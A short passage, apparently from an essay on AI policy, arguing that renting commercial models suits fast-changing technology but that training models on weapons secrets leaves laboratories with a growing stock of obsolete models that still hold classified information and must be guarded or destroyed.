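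This is a good argument for renting computers and commercial models, which go out of date quickly, but a weaker one for training those models on weapons secrets, which can stay sensitive for decades. If the laboratories trained a new model on their records twice a year, after ten years they would have 20 models to guard or destroy, most of them obsolete but still containing secrets.
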